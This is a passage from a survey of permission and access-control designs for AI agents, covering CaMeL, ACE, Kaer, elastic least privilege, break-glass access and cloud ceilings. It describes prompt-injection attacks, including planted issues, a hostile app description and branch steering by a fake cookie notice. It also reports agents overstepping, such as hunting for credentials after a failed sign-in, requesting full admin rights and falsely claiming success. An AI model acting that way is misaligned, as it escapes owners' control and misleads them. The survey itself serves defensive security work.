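One commercial design cryptographically ties the user's approval to the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to replace the keys of a company's production accounts. The agent first lists five operations: finding the accounts, replacing two keys and updating two stored secrets. Each entry identifies the agent, action, resource and context, such as the session and time limit. The user reviews the list inside the assistant and approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the user's device. This produces a signed token containing the approved operations, and the enforcer blocks any other action.

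The signature prevents the agent, or anyone who has taken control of it, from adding operations later. But the user signs a list that the model wrote, whereas in PAuth the user signs the text of the task. The token proves that the user approved the list, but the user may not have read it carefully, and the list may not suit the task. The list may also omit important details. Permission to update a particular secret does not determine the new value, so an agent could follow the plan exactly and still store the wrong key. The developer's description of the design includes no test results.

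### Plans that run as programs

In a stricter approach, a model writes the whole plan as a program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, so the agent has no chance to depart from the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a widely studied system of this kind, in 2025.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model writes the program from the user's request and never receives what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data, but it can only supply values where the program calls for them. For the issue summary, the program would list the issues in repository A, read each one, and pass the text to the quarantined model to summarise. A planted issue could distort the summary but could not make the assistant read a private repository, because the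 program contains no call that does so.

This property, called control-flow integrity, protects the choice and order of calls but not the data that passes between them. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report online, summarises it and emails it to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the report's web page cannot make the agent send another email, but can put malicious content into the planned one.

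CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and with who may see it, and checks these labels before every tool call. Good rules for these checks are hard to write. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses CaMeL's rule for sending money, which accepts a recipient only if the user's request supplied it. The rule would block paying a bill whose account details are in an email. It would also let an attacker inflate a payment if the user named the recipient but the agent looked up the amount online.

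CaMeL has stopped attacks well in tests, but its reported task completion rates vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a rate of 67% on AgentDojo from the original research. In a later run for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the same run, Progent completed 59 tasks, but 24 attacks on it succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compared CaMeL with and without its data rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rules cut the completion rate by about half, to 37.5%, but without them some attacks succeeded.

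The setup explains some of this variation. CaMeL's planner has to write code that processes a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed it to complete a reasonable share of tasks.

CaMeL's plan is also not completely fixed. If the program fails, CaMeL retries in a loop that runs outside the interpreter enforcing the rules. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, each new attempt depends on error messages from the previous one, but CaMeL treats the new attempt as free of untrusted data.

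### ACE and the choice of a low-privilege plan

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, apply the same idea to assistants that use third-party apps. They treat the apps' descriptions as untrusted, as well as their outputs. In an attack they demonstrated on an earlier system, a taxi-fare app's description told the planner to leave out a competing app, and the planner did so. ACE handles a request in four steps:

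1. A model that sees only the user's request invents the apps it would like to have, such as a document loader and a text summariser, and writes a program that uses them.
2. Another model matches each invented app with installed ones. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description cannot harm another's chances.
3. Software checks where the program sends data. It rejects a program that passes bank details to an email app without clearance for financial data, for example.
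4. The program runs, with each app isolated in its own container and limited to the privileges it needs.

When several installed apps are suitable, ACE compares the privileges that the resulting plans require. It ranks one plan above another if the first plan's privileges are a strict subset of the second's. A plan that needs network and file access therefore ranks above one that also needs system access. If one plan needs only network access and the other only file access, ACE ranks neither above the other. ACE uses derived permissions to choose the plan, whereas most systems that derive permissions take the plan as given.

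On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, no injected instruction caused ACE to run an attacker's app. ACE chose the right app and ran it without error in 75% of cases, and in 85% in a 2026 revision with the same pair of models. These rates are weak evidence of how ACE would perform on harder tasks, since each case needs only one app and the score does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

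Having the complete program also allows checks that can't be done on individual calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole program against rules about the order of actions before the program runs. If the program breaks a rule, the system gives the model an example of the failure to help it repair the plan. In 59 of 75 AgentDojo cases, this advance check and CaMeL's own checks gave the same result on whether to block the plan.

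### A need that appears at step three

Suppose the coding assistant declares this plan for the build repair, and a deriver grants one permission for each step:

| Step | Permission |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the failed job's log | Read job logs in A |
| 2. Create a branch for the fix | Create branches in A |
| 3. Read the code that failed | Read files in A |
| 4. Push the correction | Push to A |
| 5. Open a pull request | Open pull requests in A |

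At step three, the assistant finds that the build loads a settings file from repository B, which is private. It cannot fix the fault without reading that file, so the permissions derived from its plan are missing one that it needs. B belongs to the same web project as A, C and D, and the developer has access to 50 repositories in total. The system could respond in several ways, each with a different risk if an attacker planted the reference to another repository.

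| Response | Effect on the repair | What a planted reference could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It stops, leaving an unused branch | Nothing further |
| Let the agent replan freely | It continues | Any of the other 49 repositories |
| Let it replan within the web project | It continues | B, C and D |
| Ask the user | It waits for an answer | Whatever the user approves |

Refusal is safest but fails a legitimate task. Free replanning completes the task, but the revised plan depends on text in the repository, which an attacker may have written. The danger is greater because the assistant can still push to A and, if A is public, could copy private settings into it. The third option reduces the number of exposed repositories from 49 to three, although somebody has to choose the boundary in advance. Asking the user helps most if they know whether A's build depends on B, and little if they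 approve without reading.

A much stricter rule would remove the dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that, if the agent never gets the tools back, this stops injections that each make one call on a schedule fixed in advance. The guarantee does not cover an untrusted planner or a model that inspects a secret before deciding whether to obey. The rule would also severely hamper the build repair. If the log counts as untrusted and pushing as dangerous, then at step one the assistant would lose the ability to push.

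### The replanning problem

The main objection to fixing a plan in advance is that useful agents change their plans constantly. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that must fetch last week's sales from a billing service. The service has moved to a new address, so an agent with a fixed plan could repeat the same failed call and never finish. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each failure determines what the agent must read or change next. Oota and colleagues' coding agents seldom completed their declared steps in order. We can learn little about this problem from CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, because few of that benchmark's tasks require a new plan.

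One remedy is to write the alternatives into the plan as conditional branches. For example, the agent could look up the new address if the billing service does not respond. Foerster and colleagues took this furthest, with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner wrote programs with an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that were not held to a plan. Branches can therefore cover more situations than one might expect, but the agents perform considerably worse than unrestricted ones.

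Branches also weaken least privilege. If a plan has k branches and branch i needs the permissions Nᵢ, a deriver that grants everything at the start must grant

N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ.

About half the steps in these computer-use plans were alternatives that a given run never used, so permissions needed only for those steps would be unnecessary for that run. An attacker may also be able to influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent followed its plan for dismissing such notices and clicked on the advertisement.

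Another remedy is to allow only certain kinds of amendment. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for teams of agents; four of the researchers had also worked on ACE. When an agent cannot finish its task, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing input or a missing capability. The planner receives this reason but none of the agent's own words, so the agent cannot slip an instruction into its report. The planner can then make seven kinds of change to the unfinished work, such as retrying a step, giving it to another agent or adding a new step.

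Before accepting the new plan, software checks the permissions in every step. Let Cⱼ be the capabilities that step j would use, Aⱼ those its agent offers, T those the user allowed for the task, and Xⱼ any extra ones the user has approved for that step. The plan must satisfy

Cⱼ ⊆ Aⱼ ∩ (T ∪ Xⱼ) for every j.

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark of 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the agents discover only during the work, and 14 goals for an attacker who controls one agent. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which replans freely and has no such defence, and with ControlValve, which fixes the permitted sequences of agents in advance. These are the results with the model gpt-5.6-sol:

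| System | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |

Replacing the fixed list of reasons with free text (second row) let the agents complete more tasks, but also let about three times as many attacks succeed. Most of the tasks that Kaer failed required the planner to learn a fact discovered during the work, such as where some data was stored. The build repair has the same difficulty, because the assistant could tell the planner that a file was missing but not that the file was in repository B. With another model, deepseek-v4-pro, Kaer completed only 41.4% of tasks, the lowest of the five systems tested.

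Most of the remaining attacks did not involve replanning. A malicious agent could claim success without doing its work, or use its output to pass an injected instruction to the next agent. Mallick and colleagues added a model to check the outputs of steps reported as successful. In a test where the malicious agent always reported success, this raised the share of attacks Kaer stopped from about 87% to 96.8%.

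The purpose of the task can also limit amendments. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) require every new subgoal to stay within a structured contract that the user or a trusted service has approved. In their example, an agent may select an unreviewed version of some software and may direct public traffic to the selected version, but it may not do both unless someone has reviewed that version. If the agent replans and drops the review, the system rejects the new plan before any traffic moves. A simple list of permitted actions would not block this plan, because each action is acceptable alone.

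The system allowed no forbidden outcome in 48 test cases where the plan had drifted, and it completed all 48 matching legitimate cases. Zhu and Wang had described the possible actions and states of these cases in advance, so the results show that the check works once someone has written an accurate contract, but not how easily a user's request can be turned into one. A contract limited to repository A would still block the build repair, while one covering the whole web project would allow it.

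If no permitted amendment is enough, the system can seek fresh approval. Microsoft's toolkit can require the agent to declare a new plan, and Kaer asks the user about the specific missing capability. The user's grant applies only to that step and the agent doing it, so it lapses if the planner gives the step to another agent. If the user refuses, the planner has to find another repair or abandon the task. To reduce these interruptions, Xiang and colleagues propose having a model judge some amendments instead. The model would receive only a structured record of the task and the proposed change, not the web pages or messages that prompted the change. They have not tested this proposal, and the model could still approve a harmful change that looks relevant to the task.

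## Granting access on request: just-in-time elevation and break-glass

With just-in-time elevation, the agent starts with very little access, asks for more when a need arises, and loses the extra access soon afterwards. This approach largely avoids having to predict what a task will require. In the build repair, nobody could tell from the developer's request that the fault would lead to a settings file in repository B, but once the assistant has traced the fault that far, it can name the file it needs to read.

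In a post on tool access, Microsoft (2026) argues that an agent should not get broad access just because it might need a tool. Predictions can also grant too little access, as when Noyan's classifier withheld a necessary permission in about a fifth of tasks.

Granting access on request also shortens how long an agent holds each permission. The coding assistant's broad token gives it 1,500 permissions, or 12,000 permission-hours over an eight-hour day. If the assistant instead held the five build-repair permissions for 12 minutes each, the total would be one permission-hour.

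These gains depend on a person or system judging each request well. By the time the agent asks for access, it may have read text an attacker wrote. Even without an attacker, it may ask for too much. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

### Privileged access management

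Security teams developed just-in-time elevation for human administrators, as part of a practice called privileged access management. A typical system works like this:

1. An administrator makes an employee eligible for a role. The employee may now ask for the role but does not yet hold it.
2. When the employee needs the role, they request it for a particular resource and period.
3. They give a reason, often with the number of a support ticket.
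4. A colleague approves the request, or the system approves it automatically if the role carries little risk.
5. The system activates the role and starts a timer.
6. While the role is active, the system logs what the employee does and may record the whole session.
7. When the time runs out, the system withdraws the role, and the employee must make a new request to get it back.

An attacker who takes over the employee's account between activations gains much less than if the employee held a permanent administrator role. Somebody still has to predict which roles the employee might need, but the prediction can be loose because eligibility alone gives no access. The eligible roles set a ceiling on the permissions the employee can ever hold.

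At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends its version of this system, Privileged Identity Management, to AI agents. Administrators can also monitor and review recordings of privileged sessions. Another new feature uses AI to recommend the least privileged role for a user's task, acting as a deriver whose output is only a suggestion. In a December update, Microsoft (2026) made generally available a feature that lets organisations run their own checks when someone activates a role, such as confirming that the support ticket in the request exists.

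Some of the seven steps suit agents better than others. Expiry works well because software enforces it. For example, Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub already issues applications tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. But an agent can copy a repository in seconds, so an hour is a long time. The written reason is less useful than an employee's because the agent composes it, but session records still help investigators.

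### Dynamic permissions in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft has a more ambitious plan for agents, called Dynamic Permissions, which Abdo (2026) announced on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Under the design, an agent starts with minimal or no authority, then receives permissions for an approved task that expire when the task ends. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) adds that company rules and the sponsoring employee's own rights limit these permissions, so the agent can never gain authority that the employee lacks.

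A grant that was sensible at the start of a task can become dangerous once the agent has read something untrusted. Microsoft therefore plans to combine Dynamic Permissions with Dynamic Agent Risk, which continually assesses the agent's behaviour, and Dynamic Conditional Access, which uses that assessment to narrow the agent's access or require a person's approval. For instance, an agent might lose permission to change company data but keep permission to read it. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, describes the broader aim as treating agents like insiders.

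The preview that appeared in November did much less. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, explored it in a test environment on 17 November. An administrator groups resources into a catalogue and turns on "permission remediation", which Microsoft describes as detecting and correcting excessive permissions. Separate pages list any excess access it has detected and the rules against one identity holding certain roles together.

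The preview did not support many resource types. It showed "Not applicable" for one group of users and "Unable to check" even for applications. Bradley notes that an empty list of detections means only that the current view has no findings. An empty list is therefore not evidence that an agent's access is tightly restricted.

*MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026), published three days later, also describes the preview as a way to find agents that hold more permissions than they need. This is closer to policy mining than to just-in-time elevation, because it starts from the access an agent already has. The pages that Bradley describes do not include a deriver that turns an approved task into permissions. But Bradley's account is one person's first look at the preview on its opening day, and Microsoft may add the rest of the design.

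Microsoft (2026) also moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview the same day, which lets security teams restrict a risky agent while its employee keeps working. The agent must have its own identity for this to work, because restricting a shared account would stop both. Microsoft's earlier access packages put time limits on agents' access. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), these packages standardise access for many agents with the same needs, so they fit a type of agent rather than a single task.

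### When approval becomes a habit

Asking a person to approve each elevation works only if the person sometimes refuses. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

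The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. The rate for ordinary users could be considerably higher than 13.6%, but the decline within sessions is harder to explain by these factors.

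Frequent requests for narrow permissions also lead people to turn the prompts off, which can give the agent the broad permissions the system was meant to avoid. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that in 80 of them, users had allowed all actions without prompts.

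In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, the prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. When the coding assistant asks to read a file in repository B, the developer needs to know what led it to request the file and what else it can do with the contents.

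People seem to examine plans more carefully than individual prompts. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. But they may have rejected a plan because they disliked the proposed code rather than because the plan was unsafe, so this only weakly supports approving whole plans instead of single steps.

Reducing the number of prompts could make the remaining ones more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively, because each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer 90% of dangerous requests but so few harmless ones that the reviewer stays as alert as the testers were early on, when they stopped 17% of the dangerous requests they saw. The reviewer would then stop 0.90 × 17%,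 or about 15%, of all dangerous requests. Without the filter, the reviewer would stop about 5% after the fiftieth request. The filter would triple the share stopped late in a session, but about 85% of dangerous requests would still get through.

An attacker can exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also describes a more demanding form of approval in Amazon's agent platform, where the system can hand control to a person who changes the proposed action or adds information before the action runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes other remedies, such as adding deliberate friction, rotating reviewers between tasks, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the agent's output.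 These measures might keep people alert, but they would also slow the work that just-in-time elevation is supposed to permit.

Past approvals are also a poor basis for automatic rules. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A system that learned from those approvals would treat fatigue as a preference for broader access.

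### Letting a classifier approve requests

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic delegates most approvals to a language model classifier. Claude Code allows file reads and edits within the project, and the classifier decides whether to allow riskier actions, such as shell commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the decision. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because injected instructions usually arrive there.

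A quick first check flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower check then reconsiders them. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise overwriting the history of a shared code branch.

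In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. These results favour the classifier over a tired reviewer, but not necessarily over a careful one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Like a deriver that works from the user's request, the classifier has the difficult task of determining what a short instruction authorises. But it has the advantage of assessing one definite action instead of predicting every action in advance.

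### Elastic least privilege

An alternative is to attach a price to access, so that large or repeated requests meet growing resistance before they reach a person. Parkinson and colleagues proposed such a system, elastic least privilege, in October 2026. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can lease more for a limited time, up to a ceiling set by its owner, and each lease draws on a budget that refills gradually. (They call the owner's limit an "envelope" and use "ceiling" for forbidden combinations of permissions.)

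The component that issues credentials calculates the cost. For the extra permissions an agent holds at any moment, the cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w),

where the sum covers all the leases. It depends on three quantities:

- The weight w reflects what the permission can change. In the example it is 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and it could be 9 for administration.
- The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If the agent has a fraction φ of the properties in that combination, s = 1 / (1 − φ).
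- The factor h starts at 1 and grows when requests come in quick succession. Each earlier request adds 0.25 at first, and this addition halves every 30 minutes.

The example forbids an agent from combining three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent with one of them has s = 1.5. An agent with two has s = 3 and cannot pay to get the third. Read leases last up to 60 minutes and write leases up to 20.

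Parkinson and colleagues apply this to the build repair in repository A. The assistant's baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted text, so s starts at 1.5. At minute 40, it leases permission to read A's code. At minute 46, after finding the fault, it leases permission to write. Because A is public, writing there counts as a way to send data out, so s doubles to 3. The earlier request also raises h to about 1.22 for the new lease. The assistant pushes the fix and gives up both leases at minute 52.

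| Time | Permissions leased | Cost per minute | Cost for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 40 to 46 | Read A | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| Minutes 46 to 52 | Read and write A | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

If the assistant had leased both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the cost would have been 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units. Releasing both after 12 minutes would have reduced the cost to 144 units, a saving of 96. Waiting to request write access saves another 51 units, so most of the saving comes from early release.

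Parkinson and colleagues chose the example's numbers to show how the system behaves, and produced the results with a short simulation rather than an experiment.

The proposal's most distinctive feature is that it gives these costs to the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. For each possible action, the planner would receive the added cost of the permission required, along with the current cost of its unused permissions. It could then choose a cheaper route or give up a lease. Earlier schemes, including a 2004 proposal for "risk tokens" in the US intelligence community, charged people for risky access. Constant pricing decisions are a burden for people, but a model can compare prices before every action.

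It is unknown whether models would respond to the costs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. A planner might likewise ignore the costs, or save so much of its budget that it fails to finish the task. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents given no cost information, an instruction to prefer least privilege, visible costs alone, or visible costs with an enforced budget. This would show whether seeing the costs changes behaviour or only enforcing the budget does.

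The budget restricts the agent even if the planner ignores it. Let e be the total weight of the leased permissions, b the budget at the start of a period, r the refill rate and Δ any extra credit the owner approves. Then, over a period from t₀ to t₁,

∫ e dt ≤ b + r × (t₁ − t₀) + Δ.

In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. Without extra credit, total spending over any hour cannot exceed 900 units, equivalent to 300 minutes of write access to a single repository. The multipliers lower the true limit.

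In a second simulated case, an injected instruction tells the assistant to collect the user's private code while it summarises public issues. The assistant requests one private repository per minute, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute by the eighth. The assistant cannot afford the ninth, and the owner then receives a single combined request that grows to cover 22 private repositories. During an issue summary, this looks much stranger than 22 separate prompts would.

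The assistant has still read eight private repositories by then. A separate rule against dangerous combinations, not the budget, prevents it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. Their guarantee also requires every route to a resource to pass through the component that issues credentials, so the budget would not limit a tool that keeps its own broad token. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work, although that would at least alert the owner.

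If the agent leases the same permission in many tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues treat repeated use as evidence of need but not of safety, so the owner must review each suggestion. An owner who approves suggestions out of habit would slowly recreate the broad role.

### Break-glass access

All these systems sometimes refuse or delay access, which can be disastrous in an emergency. Break-glass access lets an authorised person override the normal rules at once. The override raises an alarm, and someone reviews it afterwards. The term comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can break but others will notice.

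Cloud administrators use break-glass accounts when normal sign-in fails, for example because a faulty policy has locked everyone out. Microsoft advises organisations to keep at least two such accounts that belong to no individual and permanently hold the most powerful administrator role. Staff store the credentials in separate secure places. Administrators usually exempt at least one account from the rules that might cause a lockout. For instance, the sign-in policy that Microsoft's new Identity Risk Reduction Agent recommends excludes break-glass accounts.

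The exemption makes these accounts valuable to attackers, so organisations add other controls. Any sign-in should alert the security team, which checks that there is a real emergency. Afterwards, a reviewer compares the log of actions with the incident record. Staff then replace the credentials and lock the new ones away, since anyone who used the old ones could have kept a copy. They also need to test the accounts regularly, because otherwise they would discover a forgotten key or an expired credential only in an emergency.

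Hospitals use a similar override for patient records. A doctor who tries to open the record of a patient on another ward may see a warning and a request for a reason. Once the doctor gives one, the record opens immediately and the system marks the access for review. Doctors usually use their own accounts, so there is no shared credential to replace afterward. The override deters misuse because doctors know the hospital can trace the access and punish them for it.

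Overrides can easily become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a month of access logs from hospitals in Central Norway. Staff had used overrides to open more than half of the patients' records, and over two in five users had used them. The paper concluded that overrides were too common to be considered exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases that gave reviewers no useful information.

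This 20-year-old study covers only one records system, but it identifies a general danger. If the normal rules are too narrow for everyday work, people will use the emergency route for ordinary tasks, and the few real abuses will be hard to find among them. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the informative reasons to identify which normal rules to widen.

Two formal models try to make overrides more disciplined. Povey (1999), in *Optimistic Security*, proposed allowing exceptional actions and enforcing the rules afterwards, provided that the system can recover. Suppose V is the set of valid states of a system and an exceptional action T changes a state x to T(x). The action may leave the system in an invalid state, but there must be a compensating action C such that

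C(T(x)) ∈ V.

A mistaken change to a bank record can meet this condition if the bank keeps the old value, but reading a private medical record cannot, because the reader can't be made to forget it. Povey's approach therefore protects data better from damage than from disclosure.

Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, divided emergencies into levels, each with its own policy. If level m is more serious than level k, and A(P) is again the set of actions that policy P allows, then

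A(Pₖ) ⊆ A(Pₘ).

Each level can also carry obligations, such as keeping a detailed log or notifying a supervisor. A user in a small emergency therefore gets a small extension of the normal rules instead of an account that can do everything.

### Should an agent be able to break the glass?

The main argument for letting an agent invoke break-glass access is speed. If a database starts losing records at three in the morning, an agent might be able to stop the damage long before an engineer wakes up. Refusing access may also lead the agent to do something worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent whose sign-in had failed began searching files and settings for other credentials. Break-glass access would at least raise an alarm and leave a clear record.

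However, break-glass depends on deterrence, which does not work on an agent. Holding the agent's owner responsible might make the owner more careful about deploying it but would not restrain the agent while it works. An attacker could also use an injected instruction to fake an emergency. The agent could copy the data before anyone answered the alarm. Agents that meet obstacles many times a day could trigger so many alarms that reviewers would stop reading them, much as users stop reading permission prompts.

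These objections are decisive against giving an agent a general emergency account, but weaker against a narrow emergency level that the owner defines in advance, as in Brucker and Petritsch, and limits to reversible actions, as in Povey. The owner might let an agent pause a failing job or put a database into read-only mode, but not read private records or delete anything. A monitoring system that the agent cannot alter should confirm the emergency, so that text in the agent's prompt cannot unlock the access on its own.

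For anything beyond that level, the agent can alert a person, who decides whether to grant break-glass access. Claude Code's auto mode already falls back on a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and stops if it is running unattended. Stopping is a reasonable default for coding work, which can usually wait until morning, but an operator whose systems cannot wait needs an engineer on call.

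## Fixed limits that no plan can widen

Just-in-time elevation and break-glass access both let an agent gain permissions while it works, often for reasons the agent itself supplies. A more conservative view is that stating an intent should never grant authority. Under this view, owners set limits before the agent starts, and the system that derives permissions from the plan may only remove permissions that those limits allow.

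The argument for fixed limits is that a limit is useful only if it still works when everything the model writes is wrong. OpenAI advises companies that authorization controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Noyan points out that an agent might learn to evade a monitor but cannot use a credential it doesn't have.

### The intersection rule

Let U be the permissions the user holds, K the agent's ceiling, and D the permissions a deriver computes for the task. The agent's effective permissions are

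E = U ∩ K ∩ D.

Ideally D contains exactly what the task needs, but E stays within U ∩ K even if the deriver is wrong or someone has manipulated it.

Suppose the coding assistant has to summarise the issues in repository A, and a planted issue leads it to declare a false plan. Its service account is allowed to deploy the company's website, but the developer is not.

| Permission | User holds it (U) | Within the ceiling (K) | Honest plan (D) | False plan (D) |
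|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and read issues in A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read private code in B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deploy the website | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The honest plan gives the assistant access only to the issues. With the false plan, the assistant requests everything in the table, but it still cannot delete A or deploy the website. It does gain access to the private code in B, because both fixed limits allow that.

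Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration of the rule for users and agents. A user, Bob, can open three of five documents because he has Finance and Admin access. When he delegates to an agent with Finance and Engineering access, the agent can open only two of those three, a financial report and a public summary. If that agent delegates to another, the system intersects the permissions of the user and every agent in the chain, so each step can reduce access but never expand it.

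### Ceilings in cloud systems

AWS lets administrators attach a permissions boundary to a user or role. The boundary limits what other policies can grant but grants nothing itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user's boundary covers three services, and her only other policy allows creating users. She can't do anything, because the boundary excludes creating users and no policy grants her access to the three services.

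Boundaries also make it safer to delegate policy writing. In another example, an administrator lets an employee create accounts, but only with the company's boundary attached. When the employee forgets to attach it, AWS rejects the request. An owner could similarly let an automatic deriver write policies for a role whose boundary the deriver cannot change.

These boundaries have gaps, however. Some resources have their own policies, and a resource policy that names a user or a temporary role session can grant access that the boundary merely omits. An explicit denial in the boundary prevents this, so an owner should explicitly deny the most dangerous operations.

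Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has proposed a separate upper limit on an agent's permissions for each run. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, an owner approves a template for each type of task. A template might allow a reconciliation job to read three tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system keeps only the permissions that the template allows and that both whoever started the run and the agent service hold, then applies the resource owners' rules.

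Not even a person can widen the resulting ceiling during the run. This is stricter than Kaer or elastic least privilege, which both let a person approve extra access partway through. An agent that needs more access must wait for a newly authorised task. The system can use its logs to suggest changes to the template, but a person reviews the suggestions, and any changes affect only future runs.

### Mandatory access control for agents

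Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that ordinary users and programs cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for agents in a system called SEAgent. SEAgent labels each tool, agent and database with properties such as how sensitive its operations are and whether anyone has verified its contents. It records how information passes between them and checks each new action against rules about those paths.

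One SEAgent rule blocks sensitive changes after an agent reads unverified external content. Another prevents an unverified agent from reaching sensitive tools through a trusted one. In a case study, a web-search agent with hidden instructions asked a smart-lock agent to open the user's front door. The lock agent had permission to open it, but SEAgent traced the request to the unverified agent and blocked it.

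No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39% succeeded against an undefended agent on AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues used another benchmark, API-Bank, to measure SEAgent's effect on legitimate work. It wrongly flagged none of the tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used three or more. With SEAgent, the agent's tool calls were correct slightly more often, except in two-tool tasks, where the share of correct calls fell from 79% to 71%.

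The false-alarm rate might be much higher on AgentDojo, where more of the tasks require acting on untrusted text. The results also depend on accurate labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. Both false alarms occurred because Wikipedia was labelled as unverified. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted, but almost anyone can edit it.

SEAgent is also less strict than its name suggests. It allows any action that matches no rule, and when a rule requires it to ask the user, the user can create a permanent exception.

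### Why some limits must concern combinations

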